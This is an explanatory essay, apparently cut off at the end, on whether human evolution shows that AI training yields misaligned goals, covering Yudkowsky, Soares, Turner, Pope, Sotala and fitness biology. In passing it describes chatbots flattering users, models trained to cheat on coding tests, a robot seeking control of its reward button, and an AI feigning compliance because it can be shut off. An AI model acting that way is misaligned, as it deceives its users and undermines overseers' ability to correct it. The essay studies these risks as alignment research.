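# The shard theorists' case against saying that humans are misaligned with evolution

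## What is the argument from evolution, and what do shard theorists say against it?

People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous often argue from human evolution. For millions of years, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants. Yet humans today care about things like food, sex, friendship and music, and hardly any of them try to spread their genes as widely as they can. If such a long and strict process produced creatures who want other things, a company that trains an AI towards some goal cannot count on the AI wanting that goal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed an account of how minds acquire values called shard theory, reject this use of evolution. Their objections differ more than the shared label suggests, and Pope accepts the argument's premise that humans mostly want things other than spreading their genes.

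Under natural selection, genes that help animals survive and reproduce a little better than their neighbours become more common, because offspring inherit them. Biologists measure this success as inclusive genetic fitness (from here on, fitness), which is how far an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its help to kin. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so a woman who has one child fewer in order to help her sister raise two more neither gains nor loses fitness. Fitness is also relative, so a gene whose copies multiply more slowly than its rivals' makes up a shrinking share of the gene pool.

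Two other terms in the evolution argument come from machine learning. The outer objective is the quantity that a training or selection process is said to optimise. Engineers choose an AI's outer objective, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text, or a reward, which is a number that determines how training changes the system after it acts. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, then makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each of which reduces the error or raises the reward. Inner misalignment means that the trained system pursues goals other than the outer objective. In the evolution argument, fitness is the outer objective and human desires are the goals that emerged.

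Contraception is the usual example. Among early humans, sex led to children often enough that a strong desire for sex spread the genes behind it, whether or not anyone wanted to have children or spread their genes. The pill leaves that desire unchanged but lets couples satisfy it without having a child. Some contraception is compatible with fitness, since parents who space their births may raise more surviving children. Better examples are the many people who could raise more children than they have but would rather not.

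### The premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. He had been using the example for years. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he pictured agents who really did care about fitness and nothing else. They would never have sex with birth control, they would give up candy as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing, and women past the menopause would mind their grandchildren until they became a net drain on the family and then kill themselves. Nobody lives like that. Points 15 and 16 of the 2022 list turn the observation into a forecast, with some help from point 21:

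1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for fitness, a simple and exact criterion, and for nothing else.
2. The humans who resulted do not explicitly pursue fitness.
3. In ancestral conditions their behaviour served fitness well all the same. The break came late and fast, after general intelligence had given humans technology that their ancestors lacked, contraception included.
4. Natural selection and gradient descent are alike in the respect that matters: each is an outer process that keeps whatever performs well, and neither thereby installs its own criterion as a goal.
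5. Therefore an AI trained hard on an exact outer objective will probably not want that objective, and the departure may show itself only once the AI has become very capable.

The timing in the third premise is important to Yudkowsky. He estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and he argues that even farming did not break the link with fitness. In his account, the link broke near the end, when new technology, faster cultural change and more self-reflection changed many old conditions at once. He expects AI capabilities to rise quickly too, and safeguards that worked at lower capability levels to fail at the same time.

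Yudkowsky has another argument for the fourth premise, besides resemblance. A mind with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training corrects it, whatever the training is for. Nothing similar corrects a goal that produces good behaviour in every training case and bad behaviour elsewhere, so many different goals can survive training. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment does, which he thinks is how a species shaped for reproduction came to land on the Moon and care so little about reproducing. Pope's main essay on evolution argues against the "sharp left turn", a scenario built on this idea in which an AI's alignment does not survive a sudden, general gain in its capabilities.

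Yudkowsky anticipated that some readers would find reasons why the evolution example does not apply to gradient descent. He wrote that they would be setting aside the one known case of an outer process producing general intelligence. This is a fair complaint against anyone who simply prefers other examples. It is much weaker against someone who can explain why the human case turned out as it did and show that AI training lacks the cause, because a single case supports a forecast about another only as far as the two share a mechanism.

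### Soares's three claims

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had met people who denied even the second premise. His post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res 2022) separates three claims that he thought his critics were conflating. The first, a modest one, is that humans do not literally optimise for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second, which is stronger, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The third is that AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of niceness. Soares endorsed all three but argued only for the first two.

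Soares supported the modest claim with thought experiments. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to make up for any loss in your appeal to potential mates. Soares would refuse, though a creature that wanted fitness would accept. He also asked whether almost everything you valued in your children would be gone if they moved into silicon and left their genomes behind. In the sharpest version, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms for an entity devoted solely to spreading your genes, which a fitness maximiser would consider close to the best possible offer.

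These cases test what people endorse on reflection, which is the right test if the question is what they want. They give less support to the stronger claim. Soares argued for that claim on the grounds that two goals which agree in ordinary conditions tend to diverge at the extremes, as love for one's children would diverge from concern for their genes, and that a powerful AI would push towards the extremes. He called this claim less obvious than the first, though still clear to him. One can accept that humans ignore fitness and still doubt that an AI would be as far from its makers' wishes. He also granted that evolution cannot want anything, but this did not reassure him, because an AI might find human wishes just as incoherent and care just as little about them.

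The best-known behavioural evidence in this exchange came from TekhneMakre, a commenter on Soares's post, who pointed out that sperm banks pay their donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay the banks instead, and most would at least have had their sperm tested. Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and that customers then pass over a substantial fraction of the accepted donors. The banks also ask donors to come in regularly and to abstain from orgasm between visits, which is a drawback for a man looking for a partner. Randall still counted the example as evidence against fitness maximising, but "not quite the slam dunk" it first appears. TekhneMakre accepted these points but did not change position. Randall's points explain why few men become donors, but they do much less to explain why most never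 apply. A man who cared only about fitness would be interested in even a one-in-a-hundred chance of fathering several children whom someone else would raise.

One reader, Shoshannah Tekofsky, was not persuaded. She knew people who make all their major decisions around the number and quality of their children, and she described humans as mediocre fitness maximisers whose surroundings have changed too fast. She also said that birth control now selects for people who want children directly. The commenter tailcalled replied that this describes what humanity may become, and that by her own account such people are a small minority now. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, proposed a test. If having many poor children with few prospects led to more descendants than having a few prosperous ones, a real maximiser would be drawn to that plan, not revolted by it. Tekofsky later attributed part of the disagreement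 to different meanings of "optimizer". On the ordinary meaning, in which an optimiser picks whatever best serves its goal, the modest claim still holds.

Yudkowsky and Soares still make the argument. Chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* list the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among its topics. Another page of the online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, spells out a mechanism that *AGI Ruin* left abstract. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to. A squirrel that stored food in order to reproduce would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could hold such concepts. Selection therefore kept a crude instinct that happened to work. Human taste buds have a similar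 history. Sweetness once tracked nutrition, and selection could link sugar to pleasure far more easily than it could produce an understanding of diet.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce drives that are easy to instill in the same way, and they suggest it already has. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and some chatbots now flatter people who are sliding into psychosis. This example comes from gradient descent, so it would count as evidence even if the comparison with squirrels fails. On the same page, they describe passing on genes as the "single, unified objective" of human ancestors' training, but concede in a note that natural selection is not a particularly simple or unified process. Turner's first objection starts from that difficulty.

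### Shard theory and the three objections

Turner and Pope both came to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, as doctoral students at Oregon State University. The core claim of shard theory is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, and that a learner's values grow out of whatever reward has strengthened. *Shard Theory*, an overview on which both men gave feedback, illustrates this with a baby and a lollipop. The baby's cortex starts out more or less random. When a lollipop happens to reach his tongue, the sugar sets off reward circuitry that his genes built, and the circuitry strengthens whatever his brain was computing just beforehand, such as "reach for the bright red disk". That computation is then more likely to run the next time he sees a red disk. If crying turns out to bring the disk closer, the circuitry strengthens crying too,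 and the two become linked. Over the years such pieces grow into shards, learned influences on decisions that are active in certain contexts. An adult's values are a compromise among his shards. On this account, most adults avoid heroin because they know how rewarding it would be, and their present values give them reason not to let that reward reshape them. The overview rates the theory as more likely than not to fail, and says that the theory cannot yet explain why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes.

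If this picture is right, genes influence a person's values only through a lifetime of learning. Selection could alter the plan for the brain and its reward circuitry, but it could not directly alter the desires an adult ends up with. Pope's objection depends heavily on this.

Turner objects to the first premise because he thinks fitness is not a well-defined objective. In a comment on Soares's post, he wrote that fitness has no utility function, meaning no rule that ranks the possible outcomes. Kaj Sotala made a related point in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. If they are right, there was no definite target for humans to miss.

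Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead disputes the fourth premise. He argues that causes specific to evolution explain why humans do not value fitness. He describes evolution as a two-level optimisation, in which an outer process shapes a learning process that then shapes a mind, whereas gradient descent works on the AI's own parameters. He adds that ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, so selection could not favour brains that came to care about it.

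Turner also objects that training a mind by selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. For AI, his slogan is that reward is not the optimization target. Yudkowsky says nearly the same thing in point 16, but he counts the mismatch as a failure and expects the resulting goals to be strange. Turner sees reward as a tool for shaping a mind, like a chisel for shaping wood, and thinks nobody should have expected the mind to want the reward. The mismatch alone does not show whether the mind's values are terrible or perfectly good.

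Pope accepts that there is a "near-total misalignment between inclusive genetic fitness and human values" and calls it an easily predicted result of the two-level arrangement. But he denies that it is evidence about AI. In a comment under Soares's post the year before, he had argued that humans would have ended up misaligned with fitness even in a world where inner misalignment was never a problem in machine learning. If the mismatch is just as likely whether aligning AI is easy or hard, observing it should not move anyone towards either view. The inference is valid, but its strength depends on whether Pope is right about the causes of the mismatch and whether AI training really lacks them.

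Pope's phrase is also hard to reconcile with Turner's first objection. If a quantity is too ill-defined to serve as an objective, nobody can be almost totally misaligned with it. A reader who fully accepts Turner's point therefore has to give up Pope's description of the human case, or at least restate it without the word "misalignment".

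## Does natural selection have fitness as its objective?

Whether humans missed a target depends on what it means for natural selection to have one. People who call fitness the objective of selection might mean that selection intends to produce it, that selection always increases one fixed quantity, or only that selection regularly favours whatever reproduces more. Turner's objection succeeds against the claim about a fixed quantity, but the evolution argument does not depend on that claim.

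Nobody in this dispute thinks that selection intends anything. Gradient descent has no intentions either, so this does not weaken the comparison between them.

In October 2022 Turner commented on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which Soares had published under the name So8res. Soares had asked about children who move into silicon and leave their genomes behind. Turner replied that the definition of fitness does not settle whether such a move would matter. Fitness could mean the copying of genomes, or the copying of any information pattern made from parts of one's own. The history of selection fits both definitions, because for almost all of it the only way to copy the wider pattern was to pass on DNA. Turner called this an identifiability problem and said that many outer objectives share it. He also claimed in a parenthesis, without giving his reasoning, that fitness has no utility function,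 even for small mutations of a single genotype.

The history does rule out some descriptions. The writer peralice, who rejected the evolution argument in a January 2026 essay, pointed out that selection does not favour making as many DNA molecules as possible. An animal could easily copy its genome a few extra times in every cell, yet animals generally do not, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Selection favours traits that reach new individuals. Both of Turner's descriptions are consistent with this, and the choice between them matters only in unusual cases. A man who never thinks of donating sperm passes up copies of himself under either description. Yudkowsky stressed that many goals can fit an AI's training too, so the ambiguity is not peculiar to evolution.

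### Is there a quantity that always rises?

Kaj Sotala sides with the shard theorists here, and in a 2023 essay he treats fitness as a measure of selection strength. He thanked Pope for comments on a draft. His main example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Each moth carries two copies of a gene for colour, which has a light and a dark version (allele). The breeder lets all of the palest moths breed, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the darkest, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

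| Alleles | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele went from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark allele went from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for colour and may never have heard of fitness. The two numbers measure how strongly the breeder's taste favoured one allele, and if the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness. Sotala argues that the same holds when birds do the selecting. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities. Dark ones then spread, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. In his view, selection favoured first one colour and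 then the other, and "fitness" is a name for how strongly it did so.

The best-known candidate for a quantity that always rises is the mean fitness of a population. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness (how widely fitness varies because of heritable differences). A variance is never negative, so the theorem implies that selection would never lower mean fitness in a fixed environment. But a gene's environment includes the rest of the population, which selection is changing at the same time. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, explains that this is why it is naive to read the theorem as showing that selection can never lower mean fitness.

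Natural selection can lower a population's mean fitness. Suppose that a share *p* of a population are defectors, who exploit the others, and that offspring behave like their parents. Let cooperators have a fitness of 3 − 2*p* and defectors 4 − 2*p*. Defectors always have a fitness 1 higher than cooperators, so they spread until they have taken over. Mean fitness is (1 − *p*)(3 − 2*p*) + *p*(4 − 2*p*) = 3 − *p*, so it falls from 3 towards 2 as defectors spread.

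Fisher's theorem still holds at every step. When half the population defects, cooperators have a fitness of 2 and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.5. One generation later, defectors make up 60 per cent. If the two fitness values had stayed the same, the mean would have risen to 2.6, and the theorem gives this rise of 0.1. But the extra defectors lower everyone's fitness, to 1.8 for cooperators and 2.8 for defectors, so the actual mean is 2.4. Sotala takes a similar case from a biology textbook, in which bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and have less energy left for fruit.

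In Sotala's example of bacteria, no type's share always rises. This answers anyone who would call the ever-rising share of defectors in this model the objective. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and they kill neighbours that have neither. Once only toxin-makers are left, the toxin has nothing to kill, so bacteria that make only the antidote save energy and take over. With no toxin left, the antidote is also a waste, and bacteria that make neither take over. These are defenceless, so toxin-makers can invade again.

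A utility function over types would give each type a fixed score, with each type scoring higher than the one it replaces. Antidote-only bacteria would have to score higher than toxin-makers, defenceless bacteria higher than antidote-only ones, and toxin-makers higher than defenceless ones. Toxin-makers would then have to score higher than themselves, which is impossible, so Turner is right that selection need not have a utility function over types.

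Biologists have found the same failure of ranking in laboratory yeast. Lehigh University reported that Gregory Lang's group let yeast evolve for 1,000 generations, and that an evolved clone outcompeted a recent ancestor but lost to a distant one. The yeast at the start carried a virus. *New is not always better*, a digest of the study in the journal eLife, explains that cells with this virus make a toxin that kills yeast without it. Lang's group traced the result to changes in the genomes of both the yeast and the virus.

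### Do organisms behave as if they maximised fitness?

Paternotte separates the question of whether selection maximises something from the question of whether it produces organisms that act as if they did. On the second question, Levin and Grafen (2019) report in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that most biologists interested in design have agreed for decades that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. They also report the uncontested criticism that other quantities, such as offspring number, accurately predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does.

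The usual starting point is Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping others spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha 2015) distinguishes a general version of the rule that is always true, an approximate version for weak selection, and a special version that needs further restrictive assumptions. In the general version, *b* and *c* are statistical associations between genes and fitness across the population. No individual controls these, so, as Okasha has argued, the rule can hold even if individuals do not act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness.

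Alan Grafen showed that organisms appear to maximise something close to inclusive fitness as long as the effects of others on an individual's fitness add up. Often these effects are not additive. Suppose that helping costs an animal 1 unit of fitness and gives its partner 1, that both gain another 2 if both help, and that their relatedness is one half. While helpers are rare, a helper meets another helper about half the time. It gains 2 in those encounters and loses 1 in the others, an average of 0.5, whereas animals that never help average about 0, so helping spreads. But an animal that maximised its own payoff plus half its partner's would refuse to help a partner that doesn't help, because it would lose 1 and count its partner's gain as only 0.5.

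Okasha and his fellow philosopher Johannes Martens found that another quantity, which Grafen had proposed in 1979, fits cases like this. It is a weighted average of what an animal actually gets and what it would get if its partner acted the same way, with a weight of *r* on the imagined result. Here that comes to half of −1 plus half of 2, or 0.5, which matches the outcome of selection. Paternotte proves that this quantity works for every game with two players and two possible actions, but describes a game with three actions in which it fails. He knows of no quantity that individuals appear to maximise in general. He also repeats Jonathan Birch's warning that these models cover simple traits, whereas organisms look designed mainly because of complex ones.

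Inclusive fitness is therefore a good approximation with known limits. Even where it is exact, it describes how animals behave, not what they want. An animal that wanted only food, sex and the safety of its young could act as if it were maximising fitness throughout its ancestral range.

### Does selection favour reproduction, or only particular traits?

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, accepted most of Sotala's biology and agreed that calling fitness the objective is loose shorthand. But he thought the moth breeder was a misleading model for nature. A breeder could draw "light" or "dark" from a hat, and the draw would determine which moths were fitter. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps a moth survive and reproduce, and that colour is favoured as a result. As Sotala had said, the equations are the same in both cases, but they leave out this difference in causation.

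I take Gao to be right about the wild moths, and biologists describe adaptation in much the same way.

 

Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, attribute the fit between organisms and their environments to "(quasi)-directed modifications" towards traits that increase individual fitness. Selection has an objective in the modest sense that it regularly favours heritable traits because they help their carriers reproduce, even though the favoured traits change with the environment and no overall measure keeps rising.

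Gao also denied that evolution is unlike AI training in selecting for different traits at different times. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing against versions of itself. Early in training, a tactic may earn reward because weak opponents fall for it, then stop earning reward once they learn to defend against it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's reward always came from winning. He thought the toxin cycle was more like rewarding the program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

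Gao seems to be right here, as rock-paper-scissors illustrates. A program that learns the game by playing recent versions of itself may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, although its reward for winning never changes. Likewise, selection always favours bacteria that outreproduce their neighbours, but which strategy achieves this depends on who the neighbours are. So a cycle shows that the strategies have no fixed ranking, not that the criterion has changed. Sotala's contrast does hold for an AI that learns to classify a fixed set of pictures, because the right answers stay the same whatever the AI does.

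### The weak and strong forms of the argument

The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the evolution argument. In the weak form, a drive that once served reproduction persists after circumstances change, whether or not it still serves reproduction. Likewise, an AI that pursues a goal in training may depart from it elsewhere, to some unknown degree. Sotala accepts this. In the strong form, humans were selected for fitness and now do things completely unrelated to it, so we should expect an AI to depart from its intended goal almost beyond recognition. He rejects this form, which he thinks requires evolution to have consistently optimised for one thing. If it never did, that could explain modern behaviour just as well as a sudden departure from fitness could.

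He also doubts that humans have departed very far. People evolved separate desires for sex, having children and looking after them, along with many competing desires, and have always weighed them against each other. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. People also limited family size long before the pill. In one field study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them.

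One critic answered that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the dangers and strain of pregnancy. That is a good reason to think that modern contraception changed a great deal. It does not undermine Sotala's observation that most people still want children, but wanting some children is very different from wanting as many descendants as possible.

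Gao thought the weak form was the whole argument and that it was enough. Some drives, such as blinking, more or less prescribe the behaviour. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, so the same drive can lead to entirely new actions when the world changes. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people learned how diseases work, manufactured vaccines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. An AI with an abstract drive could likewise start behaving very differently without acquiring a new goal.

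Sotala agreed that behaviour can change this much, but he thought people from the distant past would have understood the motive and might have cheered the doctors. He expected that humans would generally be happy with the result if an AI extended its drives to new situations in such a recognisable way. This reply assumes that the AI's drives were good to begin with. Gao worried about an AI that pleases people only because they can switch it off, and whose underlying drive is for something else.

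### Are humans a success by evolution's own measure?

Jacob Cannell defends the opposite view to Turner's. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he treats fitness as a real measure, roughly the number of copies of a species' genes, and argues that humans excel by it. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. If intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding, and there are none. But the lack of ruins is weak evidence unless several species became that intelligent, and there is no sign that any did except humans.

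TekhneMakre, the commenter who had raised the example of sperm banks, objected that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene can help its carriers slightly but make every member of the species reproduce a little less. Such a gene spreads through the whole species, even if this causes the species to die out, just as the defectors spread while mean fitness fell. Cannell replied that, by that standard, a gene that reached every member of a species while cutting the species from a million members to ten would count as a perfect success. He added that selection between larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre accepted that groups compete but thought that selection within species accounted for nearly all of the design of brains.

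Counting copies also does not settle which species has done best. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a post by the commenter tailcalled, ranks the bacterium *Pelagibacter communis* first by number of individuals, with about 10²⁸. Trees come first by mass, and algae and grasses by energy flow.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the identifiability problem against Cannell. He argued that evolution so far fits an algorithm that rewards only copies in literal DNA just as well as one that also rewards copies in accurate simulations, or in any material that functions like DNA. If people someday upload their minds to computers, the future could score extremely well by some of these measures and zero by others. Cannell answered that uploading is speculation and that only the historical record counts as evidence. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October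 2023 dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre replied that people's present intentions are evidence too, and that some people already hope to leave DNA behind.

The dialogue also changed TekhneMakre's mind about the word "misalignment". TekhneMakre agreed that evolution has no utility function for humans to be misaligned with, because it does not plan and has no preferences about the long-run future. But a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another, which TekhneMakre named "selection-misalignment". On this account, the counterpart of fitness in AI development is whatever test developers or training algorithms use from day to day to decide which changes to keep. Pope's description of the human case can avoid Turner's objection if it is restated in these terms.

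Even peralice grants the weakest version of the argument, that a process that selects by some criterion can produce a creature with a different goal. A commenter on tailcalled's post went slightly further, saying that this can happen even when the creature fully understands both the criterion and its own origins, as some humans now do. One example proves that this can happen, but not how often it will happen or how far the creature's goals will be from the criterion. Predicting that requires knowing how the process shapes a mind.

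## Why would selecting for something not produce minds that want it?

Turner's answer starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that the resulting agent usually does not try to maximise its reward, although textbooks often describe it that way. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For someone eating pizza, that would mean preferring the brain's reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. A high score in training does not show that an agent is a reward optimizer, because reward normally comes with the task and the agent never has to choose between them.

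One of Turner's examples is a robot that collects trash. Whenever it drops something in the bin, a person presses a button that delivers reward. The robot's network is processing images of trash and commands to its arm at that moment, so the reward strengthens links such as "if there is trash straight ahead, grab it". Later the robot works out that the button delivers the reward and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because its decisions come from habits and goals about trash, and it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of collecting trash.

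Turner suspects that the word "reward" misleads people because it sounds like something pleasant, and he suggests "cognition-updater" instead. Pope remarked that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, so that no one could use it to change its values. That would also be dangerous, but the robot would be seeking power rather than reward.

### What reward does to a network

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods of this kind, lets the network act and then applies a rule:

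change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the parameters would most quickly make that action more likely. Suppose the robot can grab a piece of trash or pass it by, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of grabbing at 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient for grabbing is 0.5. If the robot grabs the trash and the step size is 1, a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A reward of 2 raises θ to 1 and the probability to 0.73, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

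Reward enters the rule only as a multiplier. The robot does not receive it as an input, and the rule does not require the network to represent it, though the network may. If a prediction of reward inside the network helped cause the action, the update can strengthen that prediction's influence, just as it can strengthen the camera image's. The mathematics therefore shows that reinforcement learning does not produce reward seekers by definition, but it does not show how often it produces them in practice.

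Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. An experiment he worked on suggests that the reasoning behind an action also affects what a model learns. Azarbal and colleagues (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, 2025) prompted a language model to cheat on coding problems, kept only the solutions that did not cheat, and trained models on these without the prompt. GPT-4o still cheated more afterwards. About half of the written reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests.

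Turner counts this as a success for his picture of training. The support is only partial, because the models learned by copying examples and not from reward. GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot at first, also cheated less after the same training. One commenter pointed out that reinforcing a written line of reasoning does not necessarily strengthen the internal computation that produced it, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely.

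In September 2023 Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. These adjust a network's tendency to act in certain ways without building a model of how the world responds. Other algorithms can produce agents that seek reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes these values back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner thinks the theorems that guarantee this don't apply to real agents, because they require an agent to try every action at least once, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

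One critic replied that the choice of algorithm determines less than Turner suggests, because a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan, and this planner may aim at reward. Turner had allowed that some algorithms might produce reward optimizers, and that starting from a trained language model would change things in ways he had not analysed.

### Evolution as a counterexample

A common objection to Turner is that training keeps whatever earns high reward, so the surviving agents should want reward. He answers that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have produced fitness optimizers because it selected for fitness, but it did not.

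Shard theorists can use human evolution as a counterexample here and still say that it is poor evidence about AI, because refuting a universal claim takes less than supporting a forecast. A single failure refutes the claim that selecting for something always produces a mind that wants it, whatever caused the failure and however rare such failures are. The example holds even if Turner is right to doubt that fitness is well defined, because it requires only that selection regularly favoured reproduction.

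The counterexample doesn't prove much, though. A defender of the selection argument could narrow the claim to say that whenever gradient descent selects for reward, the trained system wants reward. Humans don't refute this narrower claim, as anyone who stresses how different evolution is from gradient descent has to admit.

Turner has a better argument against the narrower claim. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Agents that want any one of these score equally well, so selecting on score does not favor the agent that wants reward. This argument applies directly to gradient descent, without relying on evolution. But it is not reassuring, because an agent that wants red objects survives training as easily as one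 that wants what its designers intended. Yudkowsky bases his pessimism on the same fact.

### Why people do not want fitness

Turner's account of human values starts from a familiar problem in AI engineering. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, so they try to write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly. Before training, the AI has no concept of a tree, and nobody can predict which parts of the network will come to hold one. Turner argues that the human genome faces the same obstacle. People learn the concept of death, and the brain cells that hold it differ from one person to the next, so genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. But genes can build circuits that respond to signals arriving at predictable places. For instance, they could connect the nerves from the eye to a detector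 for cute faces, which then triggers reward.

Turner's argument is supported by evidence from people who are blind from birth. Their brains develop a markedly different layout, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others. Turner concludes that such a circuit probably does not explain why anyone cares about other people. He has become less sure of the general argument. In 2022 he thought there was less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a way to detect such thoughts, but by October 2024 he had raised his estimate to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a training technique that can roughly control where in a network particular things are learned.

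Others replied that genes can influence learned concepts indirectly. In imprinting, a crude inborn detector responds to something that usually accompanies the mother, and the young animal's brain then learns to recognize her. Hunger is another example. Bodies monitored their energy supplies long before animals had large brains, and a learning brain can discover which objects relieve hunger. These replies weaken Turner's broad claim, but both mechanisms require a cue that the body can detect at the time. Food, mates and infants supply such cues, but fitness doesn't, because it depends on how many relatives survive and reproduce over generations.

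Pope's argument about fitness relies less on neuroscience. In 2022 he gave five reasons for preferring evidence from human learning to evidence from evolution. The fifth was that evolution could not have made humans value inclusive genetic fitness. Selection works only on traits that vary, and no ancestral human had the concept, so none valued fitness more than others did. Even if someone had thought of it, the consequences would have come far too late for the brain's reward system to reinforce the idea. In a comment on So8res's post, Pope compared the task to steering a plane to a particular airport when all you can do is choose the shape of the fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

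James Payor raised two objections. He pointed out that gradient descent, like evolution, is blind. It has no separate part of the network labelled "values" to work on and keeps small changes that improve results, so it too should build up a tangle that later training does not untangle. He also denied that ancestral humans lacked the relevant ideas. He said they had some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their family, and that he shares some of those values himself.

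Pope replied that the important difference is that human evolution has two levels. Gradient descent has only one, which allows much finer correction of behaviour, but this does not answer Payor's point that the correction responds to results and not to motives. Pope agreed that ancestral humans had concepts related to descendants, and he thought it no coincidence that people today are more likely to value these than fitness itself.

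Payor's second objection nevertheless exposes a gap in Pope's argument. A person can want as many surviving grandchildren as possible without knowing anything about genes, and for most of human history that wish would have served fitness well. The missing concept explains why nobody evolved to care about fitness as biologists define it, but not why so few people have an overriding wish for descendants. To explain that, Pope has to rely on his point about delay, or on the possibility that desires for sex and for looking after children already provided most of the benefit such a wish would have brought.

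Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticized shard theory's account of human values more broadly. He argued that values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain part of the variation between people. Heritability also tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, whereas he thought shard theory implied that it should fall as experience accumulates. He added that genes never "scan" a finished heart or spine either. They build slightly different versions, and the genes behind the versions that work better spread.

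The shard theorists answered that their theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Steven Byrnes, whose work on learning in the brain influenced the theory, had an explanation for the rise with age. A child whose inborn reward system inclines her towards authoritarian ideas may never come across them at home. As an adult she meets more people and arguments, so she has more chances to find the ones that appeal to her.

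Heritability alone doesn't decide between Miller and the shard theorists, because inherited differences in reward circuitry would also produce it. Miller's comparison with hearts and spines is a stronger objection to Turner's argument about the genome. Selection can favor a heritable difference that leads people to care for their families a little more, even if no circuit finds the concept of family. But it does need such a difference, so the comparison doesn't refute Pope's argument about fitness.

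### Do language models learn to want reward?

If a missing concept kept humans from valuing fitness, the concepts an AI has when reinforcement learning begins should matter a lot. Pope expects this to help, because AIs will have a concept of human values during training. Language models also have a concept of reward, because they learn to predict text, some of it about AI training, before they learn from reward.

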